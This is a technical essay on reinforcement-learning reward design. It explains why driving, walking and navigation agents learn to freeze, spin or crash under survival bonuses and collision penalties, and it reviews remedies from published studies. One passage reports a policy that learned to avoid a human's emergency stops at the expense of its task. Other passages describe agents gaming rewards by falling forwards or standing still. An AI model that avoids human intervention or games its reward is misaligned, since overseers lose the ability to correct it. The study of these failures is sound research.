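A survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the agent has not yet failed, has the opposite effect to a step cost. With a bonus of 0.05 per step on the ten-cell road, waiting earns 5, the skilled driver averages 0.27, the novice averages −0.67, and an immediate crash earns −0.95. Even a perfect driver earns only 0.5, because arriving ends the episode and stops the bonus.

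An arrival reward may not make the car set off promptly. If arriving earns 1, the skilled driver averages 1.09 by leaving at once, 5 by never leaving, and 5.59 by waiting 90 steps before leaving, which is the best plan. A car that can keep track of time would therefore learn to delay the trip until the last moment.

Researchers who train simulated robots to walk often add a survival bonus, so that staying upright earns reward even before the robot can walk. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged figure with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each, and tested all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the figure learned to fall forwards, which briefly earns the reward for forward speed, and with a bonus of 5 it learned to balance without taking a step.

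Standing still is a different kind of failure for a walking robot than on the ten-cell road. The robot has no destination that ends the episode, so if it walks without falling, it collects every bonus plus the reward for speed. Standing is a local optimum because early attempts at walking end in falls that forfeit the remaining bonuses. Reda and colleagues found the problem worse when the policy set target angles for the joints instead of forces, which makes standing easier because a single fixed set of angles is enough to hold a pose. They avoided the problem by starting training from more varied poses.

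*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports the same behaviour with a method that tries random changes to a policy's weights and moves the weights in the directions that score well. A simulated humanoid in a standard benchmark earns 5 per step for not falling over, so standing for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. The search found policies that simply stood still. The researchers fixed this by subtracting the bonus during training, although removing it made Reda and colleagues' figure fall on its face. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may explain the different results.

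Survival bonuses are still used. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to move, gives a constant reward at each step to discourage early failure and keep the total reward positive. It also rewards following movement commands, so a robot that stands still when told to walk receives less reward.

### When a collision ends the episode

Ending an episode affects what the agent learns even when the reward function has no term for it, because the learning algorithm counts all reward after the end as zero. The ending therefore acts as a penalty if the agent could have expected positive rewards by continuing, and as a benefit if it could have expected negative ones.

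Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call the punishing version a "hidden collision penalty". They trained one-tenth-scale cars to drive fast around a track. After a collision, a separate controller backed the car away from the wall, and driving resumed. The reward was the car's speed, minus a penalty proportional to its speed at impact. Standard practice treats the collision as the end of the episode, so the value estimates leave out everything the car earns after recovering. The estimates are too low by

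γ^(τc + τres) V

where τc is the number of steps up to and including the collision, τres is the number of steps the recovery takes, and V is the value of the state in which driving resumes. The quicker the recovery, the larger the error. On a simulated copy of their laboratory track, a collision at the speed limit cost 3 under the reward as written. The return was about 26 when the car was far from a collision, and under the standard treatment it fell almost to zero just before one.

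Their method counts the rewards after recovery but discounts them for the time lost. With an average recovery of 38 steps and γ = 0.99, a collision then removes about a third of the later value instead of all of it. On the simulated laboratory track, the share of test runs that ended in a collision fell from 70% to 3%, and the average return rose from 53 to 140. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the smaller drop in estimated value near the wall, which a neural network learns more accurately than a steep one. A second change, subtracting the average reward to stabilise learning, also contributed, and neither change worked nearly as well alone. Discounting for lost time was also necessary, because every test run ended in a collision when they treated recovery as instantaneous. On the real car, with a single training run for each method, average speed rose from 1.36 to 2.00 metres per second.

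The end of an episode can influence behaviour even when the designer has assigned it no reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could press an emergency stop while a robot's existing policy was being refined. The researchers set the additional reward to zero everywhere but counted each stop as the end of the episode. The policy still learned to put avoiding stops ahead of its task, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers remedied this by treating a stop as a truncation, where the episode is cut off but the algorithm still counts the estimated value of the state that follows.

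The same distinction applies to time limits. If a limit of 1,000 steps exists only to keep training manageable, the agent should not learn to treat step 1,000 as the end of the task. Reda and colleagues found that counting the value beyond the limit significantly improved results for simulated walkers, especially those that often reached the limit. The difference could be large for a parked car with a step cost. If the limit counts as a true ending, the agent learns that the costs will stop soon when an episode is nearly over. Otherwise, it learns that they will continue, which gives it a stronger reason to drive or crash.

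The simulated robot arm in Hao's *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (November 2026) may have learned to crash as an escape. Hao trained the arm to reach a goal behind two pillars that it could not sense. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a policy trained without any penalty for coming close to the pillars collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao called this a failure to learn and changed the simulation so that the arm could pass through a pillar with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The same kind of policy then reached the goal without touching a pillar in 92.5% of tests.

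Hao did not investigate why the collapse happened. If the preliminary runs used reward values similar to the study's final ones, a plausible explanation is that the arm crashed to escape further step penalties. On every step, the arm loses 0.05 plus its distance from the goal in metres. An arm that hovered 0.4 metres away for the full 100 steps would lose 45, while one that hit a pillar would lose 0.2 and end the episode. Crashing would still not be the best policy, because an arm moving at full speed can reach the goal without a collision in about ten steps, losing roughly 3 and earning a bonus of 5.

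Another, simpler explanation is that every straight line from the starting position to a goal passes through at least one pillar. An arm that heads straight for its goal hits a pillar, and the episode ends before the algorithm receives the arrival reward. To distinguish the two explanations, one could still end episodes at collisions but add a constant that makes every step's reward positive. The arm would then gain nothing by crashing to end the episode early, but the pillars would still be in its way.

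Raising the penalty had a different effect in Hao's later experiments than in Tang and colleagues' work. Once collisions no longer ended the episode, Hao raised the penalty per step from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, again without a penalty for coming close. The arm still reached the goal without a collision in 94.8% and 90.2% of tests, respectively. It probably withstood the 50-fold increase because hovering was penalized so heavily, whereas Tang and colleagues' cars could wait at the junction without penalty.

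## How learning can settle on inaction even when driving pays

With an arrival reward of 1 and a collision penalty of 1, a skilled driver averages +0.63 on the ten-cell road, a novice −0.79 and a parked car 0. Skilled driving is therefore the best policy. But a learner that starts as a novice gets a better return by waiting than by driving, so it may stop driving before it has practised enough to learn that driving can earn more. That would be a failure of the learning process rather than of the reward.

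### How quickly the car stops trying

Suppose the car decides once per episode whether to set off, and does so with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

where v is the number that training adjusts. Let m be the expected return from setting off minus the return from waiting. Waiting returns 0, so the policy's expected return is pm, and its slope with respect to v is

p(1 − p)m

A policy-gradient method changes v in proportion to this slope. For the novice, m is −0.79, so v falls and p falls with it. A small change in v changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p changes at the rate p²(1 − p)²m. Once p is small, this is close to −|m|p², which gives

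p ≈ 1/(|m|t)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The table starts from p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1, one update per episode and no improvement in the novice's driving.

| Chance of setting off | Episodes so far | Episodes in which the car set off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 169 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 1,380 | 71 |
| 0.001 | 12,900 | 101 |

The chance of setting off never reaches zero, but the car sets off only about 30 times between episodes 1,380 and 12,900. Driving has a higher expected reward than standing still once the collision risk per move is below 6.7%, the level at which half of all trips succeed. If the car needs 60 practice trips to reach that level, it gets them within about 630 episodes, but if it needs 200, it takes about 31 million episodes. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because partial improvement would bring m closer to zero and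 slow the decline in the chance of setting off.

Even if the car suddenly drove as well as the skilled driver, it would need another 16,000 episodes to get from p = 0.001 back to p = 0.5, because the slope still contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0.

Crashes also tend to come before successes, which makes things worse. The novice crashes 8.3 times on average before it first arrives, and it has a 40% chance of crashing on all of its first eight trips. A larger penalty also gives the car less practice. With a penalty of 10, m is −8.8 and the car sets off only about nine times before p falls to 0.001, which may be why Tang and colleagues' cars stopped attempting turns when the crash penalty was 1,000. The derivation isn't specific to driving, so it also applies to, for example, a language model that can decline to answer.

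### Exploration one step at a time

Even a skilled driver can learn to stand still if it decides at every step whether to move. Suppose it moves with the same probability p in every cell and has 100 steps. Raising p slightly above zero mostly adds isolated moves, each of which risks a crash and leaves the car far from the goal. The expected return therefore falls at first and rises only once p exceeds about 4.6%. Training moves a policy that starts below that point back toward standing still, even though always moving would give an expected return of 0.63.

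*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) traces this kind of trap to the policy gradient itself, which measures the effect of changing one action and then following the old policy. In the paper's example, an agent is in one of two places, left or right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying on the right carries none, and switching carries a penalty of 2. The agent must choose "left" or "right" with the same probabilities in both places. With γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, the average discounted penalty is 1.2 for always choosing right and 5.4 for always choosing left. Yet an agent that always chooses left gains nothing from a small change, because a single step to the right adds a penalty of 2 and the old policy then adds another 2 by switching straight back. The agent benefits only if it chooses right several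 times in a row. If it chooses right with a tiny probability δ, two such choices have probability δ², which is too small to affect the gradient.

The random choices in Q-learning have a similar weakness. If 10% of choices are random and half of those are moves, a car that otherwise waits moves on 5% of steps. Even if it never crashes, it makes at least ten moves within 100 steps in only 2.8% of episodes. If 2% of choices are random, it does so in about one episode in 13 million.

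DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to draw a complete policy at random and follow it for k steps before drawing again. They prove that this method falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most a margin that shrinks exponentially as k grows. On the ten-cell road, a car that decides every ten steps whether to drive, and chooses to drive 5% of the time, makes ten moves in a row in 40% of episodes, though it spends no more time moving than the jittery car did. Grouping moves helps the skilled driver, but the novice loses an average of 0.79 per trip however it groups them.

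### Initial value estimates

Q-learning can reach the same standstill because of its starting estimates. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the car always picks the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. If the car crashes when it moves from a cell, the estimate for moving from that cell becomes negative, while the estimate for waiting there stays at zero. From then on, whenever the car reaches that cell, it stops and stays there.

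Arrivals could prevent this, but their effect spreads back only one cell per successful trip. The cell next to the goal gets a positive estimate after one arrival, and the starting cell only after ten. The car has to complete 55 particular moves without a collision for every cell's estimate to turn positive before a crash makes it negative. The skilled driver manages this about a third of the time, and the novice about once in 200,000 attempts. Random actions can get a parked car moving again, but it then faces the same odds.

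Starting value estimates at zero can also encourage exploration, depending on which actions are penalized. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved how much the choice of rewards matters. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, describes two ways of rewarding an agent for finding a goal. In the first, reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so it wanders at random, and the average number of steps to the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the second, every action earns −1. As in MountainCar, this steers the agent towards actions it hasn't tried, and the number of steps grows at worst with the cube of the number of states.

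No method that starts without knowing the map can guarantee a step count that grows more slowly than n³, where n is the number of states. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons construct a map on which any such method can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 165 for ten states.

The second scheme works because it gives every action a negative reward, even one that leaves the agent where it is. A collision penalty lowers the value estimates only for moving, so estimates that start at zero lead the agent to favour waiting. The proofs also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover a crash that ends the episode.

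Keeping the goal reward but starting all estimates at 1 has the same effect as giving a negative reward for every action. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat show that the agent favours what it hasn't tried if estimates start above r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward on every step that doesn't reach the goal, and what it has already done if they start below. On their 20-by-20 maze, starting above this threshold helped the agent find the goal sooner in the first trials, but it later took more steps than necessary because it kept exploring. They reported no runs from below the threshold because the agent took too long to reach the goal.

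With no reward for ordinary steps, waiting forever is worth zero. If the ten-cell car's estimates start at 1, with γ = 0.99, a crash on the first move lowers the estimate for moving to 0.8. Each step of waiting then lowers the estimate for waiting by a thousandth of its value, so after about 223 steps the car tries moving again. At γ = 0.92 it tries again after 28. Prescott and Mayhew's robot used high initial estimates in the same way. A survival bonus of 0.05 per step raises the value of waiting forever to 5 at γ = 0.99, so a car whose estimates start at zero will tend to repeat whatever it did first.

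### A maze in which every agent froze

The clearest evidence of such a freeze comes from a maze with an invisible path. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained six kinds of neural network to cross it, ten times each. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it within an episode of 128 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Without a penalty, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of tests, and the one without memory succeeded in 6%.

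Then the researchers subtracted 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. The success rate fell to zero for all six networks, none of which reached the goal in 20 million training steps. The agents kept choosing actions quite randomly until the episode ran out, but they stayed on tiles they had learned were safe. The part of the algorithm that estimates returns had almost no error left to correct, because nothing unexpected happened.

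Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because a perfect run never leaves the path. This is a little too strong, since an agent that has to discover the path will sometimes step off it. But the freeze is still clearly a learning failure. When the researchers added a bonus for exploring, one of the networks succeeded in 63% of episodes while leaving the path seven times per episode. Without counting the bonus, that behaviour would have earned about 0.58 per episode under the penalised reward, before discounting, compared with 0 for staying on safe tiles.

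An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes versions based on how rarely the agent has visited a state, or on how badly a learned model predicts what happens there. Malegaonkar and colleagues tried two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B gives a bonus on every step, based on how much the current observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a bonus only the first time an observation appears in an episode, and only if it is less familiar than the one before it. With either bonus, the agent stopped standing still, and in the runs the researchers list, it first succeeded within 10,000 steps.

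The average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for E3B, but only 0.3 times for NovelD. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. Their averages don't establish this, because NovelD gives a bonus on few steps. If it did so on one step in ten, the bonus on those steps would average three times the penalty, and stepping onto an unfamiliar tile could still bring a net gain in reward.

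A penalty on movement did not cause a freeze in the researchers' second maze, where the agent sees an object near the start and must later turn towards a matching one. A likely reason is that an agent that reaches the junction and guesses is right half the time. Guessing therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, while the penalty for each move is only about 0.001, so even a novice agent gains by moving. The researchers instead attribute the result to the lack of a comparable place to rest without penalty, but this is doubtful because they also mention a "done" action that carries no penalty.

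In the invisible maze, raising E3B's weight from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success to zero in a brief trial with one run for each of two networks. Even with no penalty, the network without memory did worse with E3B than without it, because it reached new tiles but could not remember the path. Neither E3B nor NovelD guarantees that the best policy under the combined reward is also best for the original task. NovelD's bonus should shrink as the maze becomes familiar over training, but E3B's resets every episode. A designer can phase out the bonus and then evaluate the policy on the original reward to be sure that the bonus affects only learning.

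### Penalty schedules and easier starts

Excessive caution can also be temporary. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on a four-lane highway with 50 other vehicles. On each step, the car earned up to 0.4 for speed between 20 and 30 metres per second and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and it lost 1 for a collision. In the first million steps, it learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By 4 million steps, it kept right more consistently and its survival rate had reached 0.85. After that, it sped up, collided more often and earned more total reward.

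This is one example run, which the researchers deliberately slowed down, and the car never had to go from parked to moving. Two advantages that a parked car on the ten-cell road lacks probably helped it recover. It kept driving during its cautious phase, so it kept gaining practice, and driving slightly faster earned more reward on the next step.

One way to keep a novice moving is the schedule that Knox and colleagues proposed, in which the collision penalty rises as the driving improves. The largest penalty at which driving still beats waiting on the ten-cell road rises steeply with skill:

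| Collision risk per move | Chance of arriving | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 1.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.817 | 4.47 |

A penalty schedule that stays below the limit in the last column never makes stopping better than driving, and it can still end at the full value of 1. If the penalty rises faster than the driver improves, m becomes negative and the decline begins again.

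Researchers who train walking robots have for years used schedules that start with low penalties and raise them during training. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a controller in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They found that high penalties on motion made standing still a good local optimum, so they multiplied the penalties by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1. The finished controller worked on the real robot and used less torque than the best earlier one (8.2 newton-metres on average, compared with 11.7), so the low initial penalties did not leave it with wasteful movements.

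*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in a smaller robot. Its reward had one positive term, for following a commanded velocity, and many penalties that a motionless robot largely avoids. The agent sometimes ignored the command and stood still. The researchers changed the reward to

r(velocity) − k × r(penalties)

and raised k from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learned to follow the command in any way it could, and then to do so smoothly.

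*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) continued this practice, raising penalties linearly from zero when training a separate expert for each robot body in a large generated collection. It reports that training became less sensitive to the size of each penalty. *Shape Your Body* (2026) also includes a coefficient between 0 and 1 in its walking reward. *GeCCo* (2025) ties some penalties to performance instead of time. Its difficulty level rises when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than five, and the penalties grow with the level. On the ten-cell road, this kind of rule would be safer than a fixed timetable, because the penalty would stay small until the agent improved.

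Another remedy is to start the car closer to the goal. With the full penalty of 1, the novice's expected return is about zero (+0.02) from three cells away and +0.6 from one cell away. If practice there lowers the risk per move to 0.10, driving has a positive expected return from up to six cells away, and at 0.05 it does from all ten. Starting one cell away also removes the problem of isolated moves, because one move reaches the goal. DeWeese and Qu note that gradient methods converge to the best policy if the policy is unrestricted and the starting states are varied enough. Consistent with this result, Reda and colleagues used more varied starting poses to stop their walking figure from merely balancing.

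### Comparing the agent with the optimal policy

These remedies help only if the reward already favours driving, which is worth checking first. In a small simulated world, value iteration can compute the exact optimal policy to compare with the agent's policy. The method recalculates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours until nothing changes. It uses the known rules of the world, so its result doesn't depend on exploration.

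Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, turns this check into a classroom exercise. An agent on a five-by-five grid has to reach a goal that gives a reward of 10. Two pits along the way normally give −10 and end the episode. Each ordinary step gives −0.1, and γ is 0.95. With these rewards, Q-learning found the best route whether 5%, 30% or all of its actions were random.

Students then change the pit's reward to +5. In all ten runs, the agent learned to head for a pit, although value iteration shows that the best policy still goes to the goal. From the start, the goal is worth 6.38 and the nearest pit about 4.0. Jueng at first thought the edited reward made pits the best destination. The agent rarely got far enough to learn about the goal, because the pit is four steps away, the goal is eight, and falling in ends the episode. When the pit's reward was +20, the agent again chose the pit in all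 ten runs, and this time it was the best choice, worth 16.86. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774, which lies between the two rewards tested.

For the ten-cell road, the test must use a collision risk that reflects how well the car could learn to drive, or a model that includes the steering decisions that determine that risk. If the calculation uses the novice's risk of 0.2, the optimal policy is to wait, which wrongly suggests a failure of the objective.

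In a realistic driving simulator, nobody can compute the optimal policy, so a competent driver has to stand in for it. If no such driver is available, researchers can train a policy with a bonus or a penalty schedule and score it under the original reward. If that policy also does worse than parking, the result proves little, because its training may have got stuck in the same way. Proving that the objective itself is at fault requires an upper limit on the return, such as zero under a collision-only reward.

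A designer who wrongly blames the reward for the novice staying parked might permanently lower the collision penalty to 0.1. The car would then start driving, but setting off would earn more reward on average than staying parked even if nine trips in ten ended in a crash. Knox and colleagues recommend changing the true reward only when it measures the outcome of the task badly, and otherwise adjusting only the terms that guide learning.

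## Navigation and driving agents trained on penalties, and what added terms did

Researchers rarely train a driving agent on penalties alone, except as a baseline for a method they prefer. Two self-driving companies published such comparisons in 2022 and 2023, and a robotics group reported a related failure in 2020. The companies used recordings of real traffic, in which most cars are already moving when an episode begins, so the problem appears as a car that slows down rather than one that never sets off.

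### Highway traffic that brakes

*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) came closest to a pure test of a collision-only reward. The researchers, at the company Waabi, wanted simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic. Their baseline agent received −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, either of which ended the episode, and 0 on every other step. The study used 465 training recordings of highway traffic, each 20 seconds long, and 167 staged emergencies such as sudden cut-ins. A single neural network controlled every vehicle except those that caused the emergencies.

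The agent avoided collisions by slowing down. After five seconds, its vehicles were on average 56.9 metres from where the human drivers had been, nearly all of it along the road. A car braking steadily at 4.6 metres per second squared from highway speed would fall that far behind.

| Training signal | Collisions | Left the road | Distance from human position after 5 s | Collisions in staged emergencies |
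|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 0.23% | 0.20% | 56.9 m | 4.3% |
| Penalties and a speed reward | 1.50% | 1.01% | 21.3 m | 7.0% |
| Cloning and penalties | 3.08% | 1.88% | 47.3 m | 4.5% |
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 2.48% | 5.0 m | 12.1% |
| Imitation under an infraction constraint | 0.38% | 0.20% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |

The penalty-only agent did very well by the standard it was trained on. It had the lowest collision rate of any method in ordinary traffic, although the difference between it and the last method in the table is within the margin of error.

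Zhang and colleagues then added a reward for driving at the speed limit, equal on each step to

0.5 × (30 − δ)/30

where δ is the difference between the car's speed and the limit. This reduced the distance from the human position by more than half, but collisions in ordinary traffic rose more than sixfold. The discount factor helps to explain the exchange. With γ = 0.79, a car that stays at the limit forever earns about 2.4, and one that stays 10 metres per second below it earns about 1.6. Slowing down by that much is worthwhile only if it avoids an immediate crash risk of roughly 23%. Under the penalties alone, slowing down was worthwhile for any reduction in risk, however small.

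Slow simulated traffic also makes poor training data. Zhang and colleagues used each method's traffic to train a model that predicts where vehicles will go, then tested it on real recordings. The average error was 15.4 metres with traffic from the penalty-only agent, 6.7 metres with the speed reward and 1.6 metres with the last method in the table.

### Slowing down among recorded vehicles

The earlier Waymo study by Lu and colleagues is further from a pure test, because its collision penalty was based on distance. Its off-road penalty was too, starting a metre inside the edge of the road, reaching 1 at the edge and never exceeding 2. A safely parked car still gets the highest possible return.

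Lu and colleagues compared an agent trained on these penalties alone with one trained by behaviour cloning, which copies the human driver's action in each recorded situation, and one trained with both. They trained each separately on all their recordings, on the most difficult tenth and on the most difficult hundredth. A run counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road. Route progress is the distance the car covers as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

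| Training scenes | Method | Failures, all test scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Cloning | 4.35% | 9.74% | 99.0% |
| All | Penalties only | 6.66% | 5.29% | 77.8% |
| All | Combined | 3.35% | 3.72% | 95.3% |
| Hardest 10% | Cloning | 3.64% | 5.79% | 98.1% |
| Hardest 10% | Penalties only | 5.60% | 4.33% | 71.1% |
| Hardest 10% | Combined | 2.81% | 2.59% | 87.6% |
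| Hardest 1% | Cloning | 6.85% | 7.66% | 94.1% |
| Hardest 1% | Penalties only | 5.98% | 4.15% | 75.6% |
| Hardest 1% | Combined | 3.38% | 3.61% | 75.0% |

The penalty-only agent covered 71% to 78% of the human distance, so it was slow but far from stationary. It failed less often than cloning in the hardest scenes, but more often across all test scenes in two of the three training settings. The Waabi agent was slower but safer, whereas this agent was often both slower and less safe.

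A likely reason is that the other vehicles in Waymo's simulator replay recorded movements and can't react. If the car brakes, the vehicle behind drives into it. Standing still is then unsafe in moving traffic, so the proof that it is optimal no longer applies. In the Waabi study, the vehicle behind usually ran the same policy and could brake too. Lu and colleagues' failure analysis fits this explanation. In 15 of 40 failures of the combined method, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for an agent trained by imitation alone. The penalty-only agent also swerved and accelerated abruptly, which probably caused some of its failures. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives a bonus for varied actions, which may also have kept it from settling on the brake.

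The combined method had fewer failures than cloning or penalties alone in every row, but its progress dropped from 95% to 75% as the training scenes became harder. When trained on only the hardest scenes, it covered no more distance than the penalty-only agent, although the three training runs varied widely.

Lu and colleagues also varied the reward on a smaller dataset. The distance-based penalty led to fewer safety events than a binary one, provided they chose its parameters well. Adding a small reward for progress significantly increased progress with no major loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse. They ran these tests to tune the combined method, in which imitation already encourages the car to move, so the results don't show how much a small progress reward would help an agent trained on penalties alone.

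### Imitation in place of shaping

In both studies, the researchers' preferred way to get the car moving was to make it resemble human drivers. Lu and colleagues' combined method maximises

expected return + λ × average of log π(a | s)

where the average runs over human recordings, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the human's action a in situation s, and λ sets the weight of imitation. If the human pulls away from a junction and the policy almost always brakes there, the logarithm is strongly negative. Parking is then no longer optimal. Imitation used this way changes the task, as a permanent progress reward would, and the designer does not have to write down what good driving is.

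Zhang and colleagues started by looking for the policy whose trajectories are closest to human ones, subject to an expected return of at least zero. Because the return is never positive, this constraint allows no infractions. A parked car satisfies it, but its trajectory is very unlike a human driver's. The penalty only has to rule out unsafe policies. Imitation then ranks the safe ones by how closely they match human driving, whereas a collision-only reward would score them all equally.

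The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian. Here the policy minimises

E[−log P(τ) − λR(τ)] − H(π)

where τ is a trajectory, P(τ) its probability under human driving, R(τ) its return and H(π) the randomness of the policy. The first and last terms together measure the mismatch with human trajectories. Nobody knows P(τ) exactly, so Zhang and colleagues replaced −log P(τ) with the distance between the simulated trajectory and the recorded one. They also found that they could drop H(π).

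In theory, training should raise λ for as long as the policy breaks the constraint. A learned policy always has some chance of a crash, so λ would grow without limit, the penalty would outweigh the imitation, and the cars would presumably brake again. Zhang and colleagues instead kept λ fixed, which turns the constraint back into an ordinary weighted penalty. Results varied little between λ = 1 and λ = 10. The distance from the human position stayed between 5.1 and 5.5 metres, and the collision rate in the staged emergencies between 3.6% and 3.8%. By contrast, in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where waiting at the junction carried no penalty, a 20-fold increase in the crash penalty made cars stop attempting turns.

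The kind of imitation mattered much more. Zhang and colleagues also combined penalties with cloning, following Lu and colleagues, and those vehicles ended up 47.3 metres from the human positions, nearly as far as the penalty-only ones. Cloning trains the policy only on situations that humans recorded. Once a car is driving more slowly than any human did, only the penalty guides it. The constrained method runs the policy in the simulator and measures how far its whole trajectory drifts from the recording, so a slow car is corrected on every step. Lu and colleagues' vehicles kept up much better with cloning and penalties, perhaps because they had 6.4 million training segments and the Waabi study had 465.

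Another option is to train an imitation policy first, freeze it, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. Zhang and colleagues tried this and got distances of 15.2 metres with the penalty in the reward and 25.7 metres with it in the training loss. In situations the frozen policy never learned to handle, the penalty can push the new policy toward poor actions.

Imitation can also be part of the reward. *Physics-informed Imitative Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Driving* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a reward of 1 whenever the car was within 0.2 metres of the human driver's recorded position at that moment, −2 for leaving the road and −10 for a collision. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 0.2 metres in a fiftieth of a second, so one that hesitates soon stops receiving the reward for imitation. The agent failed in 3.17% of runs and had a route progress of 104.6%.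 The paper lists these results beside Lu and colleagues' 3.35% and 95.3%, but Lu and colleagues used a different set of recordings, so the small difference in failures means little.

More progress is not always better. In *Waymax* (2023), the simulator Zhou and colleagues used, the progress ratio exceeds 100% when a car drives past the human's final position. In their comparison, two agents trained with a form of Q-learning reached 178% and 215%, and collided in 6.5% and 4.9% of runs. An average below 100% can also come from a mixture of cars that stop and cars that overshoot.

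Many later systems first learn to drive by imitation and are then trained with penalties. *MindDrive* (2025) refines an imitation-trained model with reinforcement learning in a simulator, using penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the road or route, and ignoring stop signs. This extra training raised the model's success rate by 5.8 percentage points. The stop-sign penalty helped considerably, which makes sense because the model could already drive and needed to learn when to stop.

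Others have dropped human demonstrations and rely on a reward that includes progress. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, gave their planner a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories and scored every one of them in each recorded scene, using the second version of the *NAVSIM* formula. The policy's weights then change in the direction

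Σ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all trajectories a, and Ψ(s, a) is the adjusted score of a in scene s. An ordinary policy-gradient method learns only from actions it has tried, so it can stop trying to move before it discovers that moving pays. This planner learns the score of every trajectory on every update and cannot get stuck in that way. The method still needs a suitable reward, because if only collisions counted, standing still would tie with every other safe trajectory. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the planner beat a strong baseline trained with human demonstrations by 2.8 to 3.8 points. The list itself comes from grouping recorded drives, so some human influence remains.

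Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used reinforcement learning to train a driver among copies of itself, then trained a camera-based planner to imitate that driver. In a simulator built from real images, the planner scored 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best rival trained on human trajectories.

### A robot that spun in place

Indoor robots have shown a more literal form of standing still. Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020), in *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments*, trained an agent to find objects in scanned buildings from camera images. It could move forward, turn left or turn right, and a collision ended the episode. The reward on each step was

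success + 0.25 × (exploration − collision) + 0.01d

where the first three terms are 1 or 0 and d is the distance moved in metres. The exploration term is 1 when the agent is far enough from everywhere it has been in the episode. Without that term, the agent learned to spin in place to avoid collisions, and had difficulty escaping from this habit. Turning never causes a collision, so for an agent that must always either turn or move forward, spinning is the equivalent of parking.

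Even with the exploration term removed, the reward was not collision-only. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.25 for a collision, so searching was worthwhile for any agent that succeeded more than 20% of the time. The spinning was therefore almost certainly a learning failure. The reward for distance did not prevent it, which is unsurprising given how small that reward was. A forward step of 0.2 metres earned 0.002, so the agent needed 125 steps to make up for one collision. Reaching a new place earned 0.25, enough to offset a collision. Morad and colleagues mention the spinning only briefly and give no figures for it.

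Morad and colleagues added a collision penalty to the method that won a 2019 navigation contest. The winning agent had trained in a simulator that let agents slide along walls. When each collision instead ended the episode with a negative reward, the same method did not learn an effective policy in five trials. Because the penalty and the early ending were introduced together, the result doesn't show which one caused the failure. Their own agent, trained with an exploration reward and a schedule that favoured easy targets at first, learned to reach targets without collisions.

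### Movement incentives in current simulators

Designers now tend to include some incentive to move from the beginning. The sizes vary enormously, both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the reward:

| System | Movement term, per second | Reward for getting somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *SceneFactory* | −1.5 below 1 m/s | 2 per metre of progress, 45 at the goal |
| Sisask and colleagues | +0.0025 at 2.5 m/s or more | 0.25 per waypoint |
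| Rowe and colleagues | +0.0025 above 2.5 m/s | 1 at the goal |
| Xiong and colleagues | +10 at 1 m/s, and more for turning | 500 at the goal |

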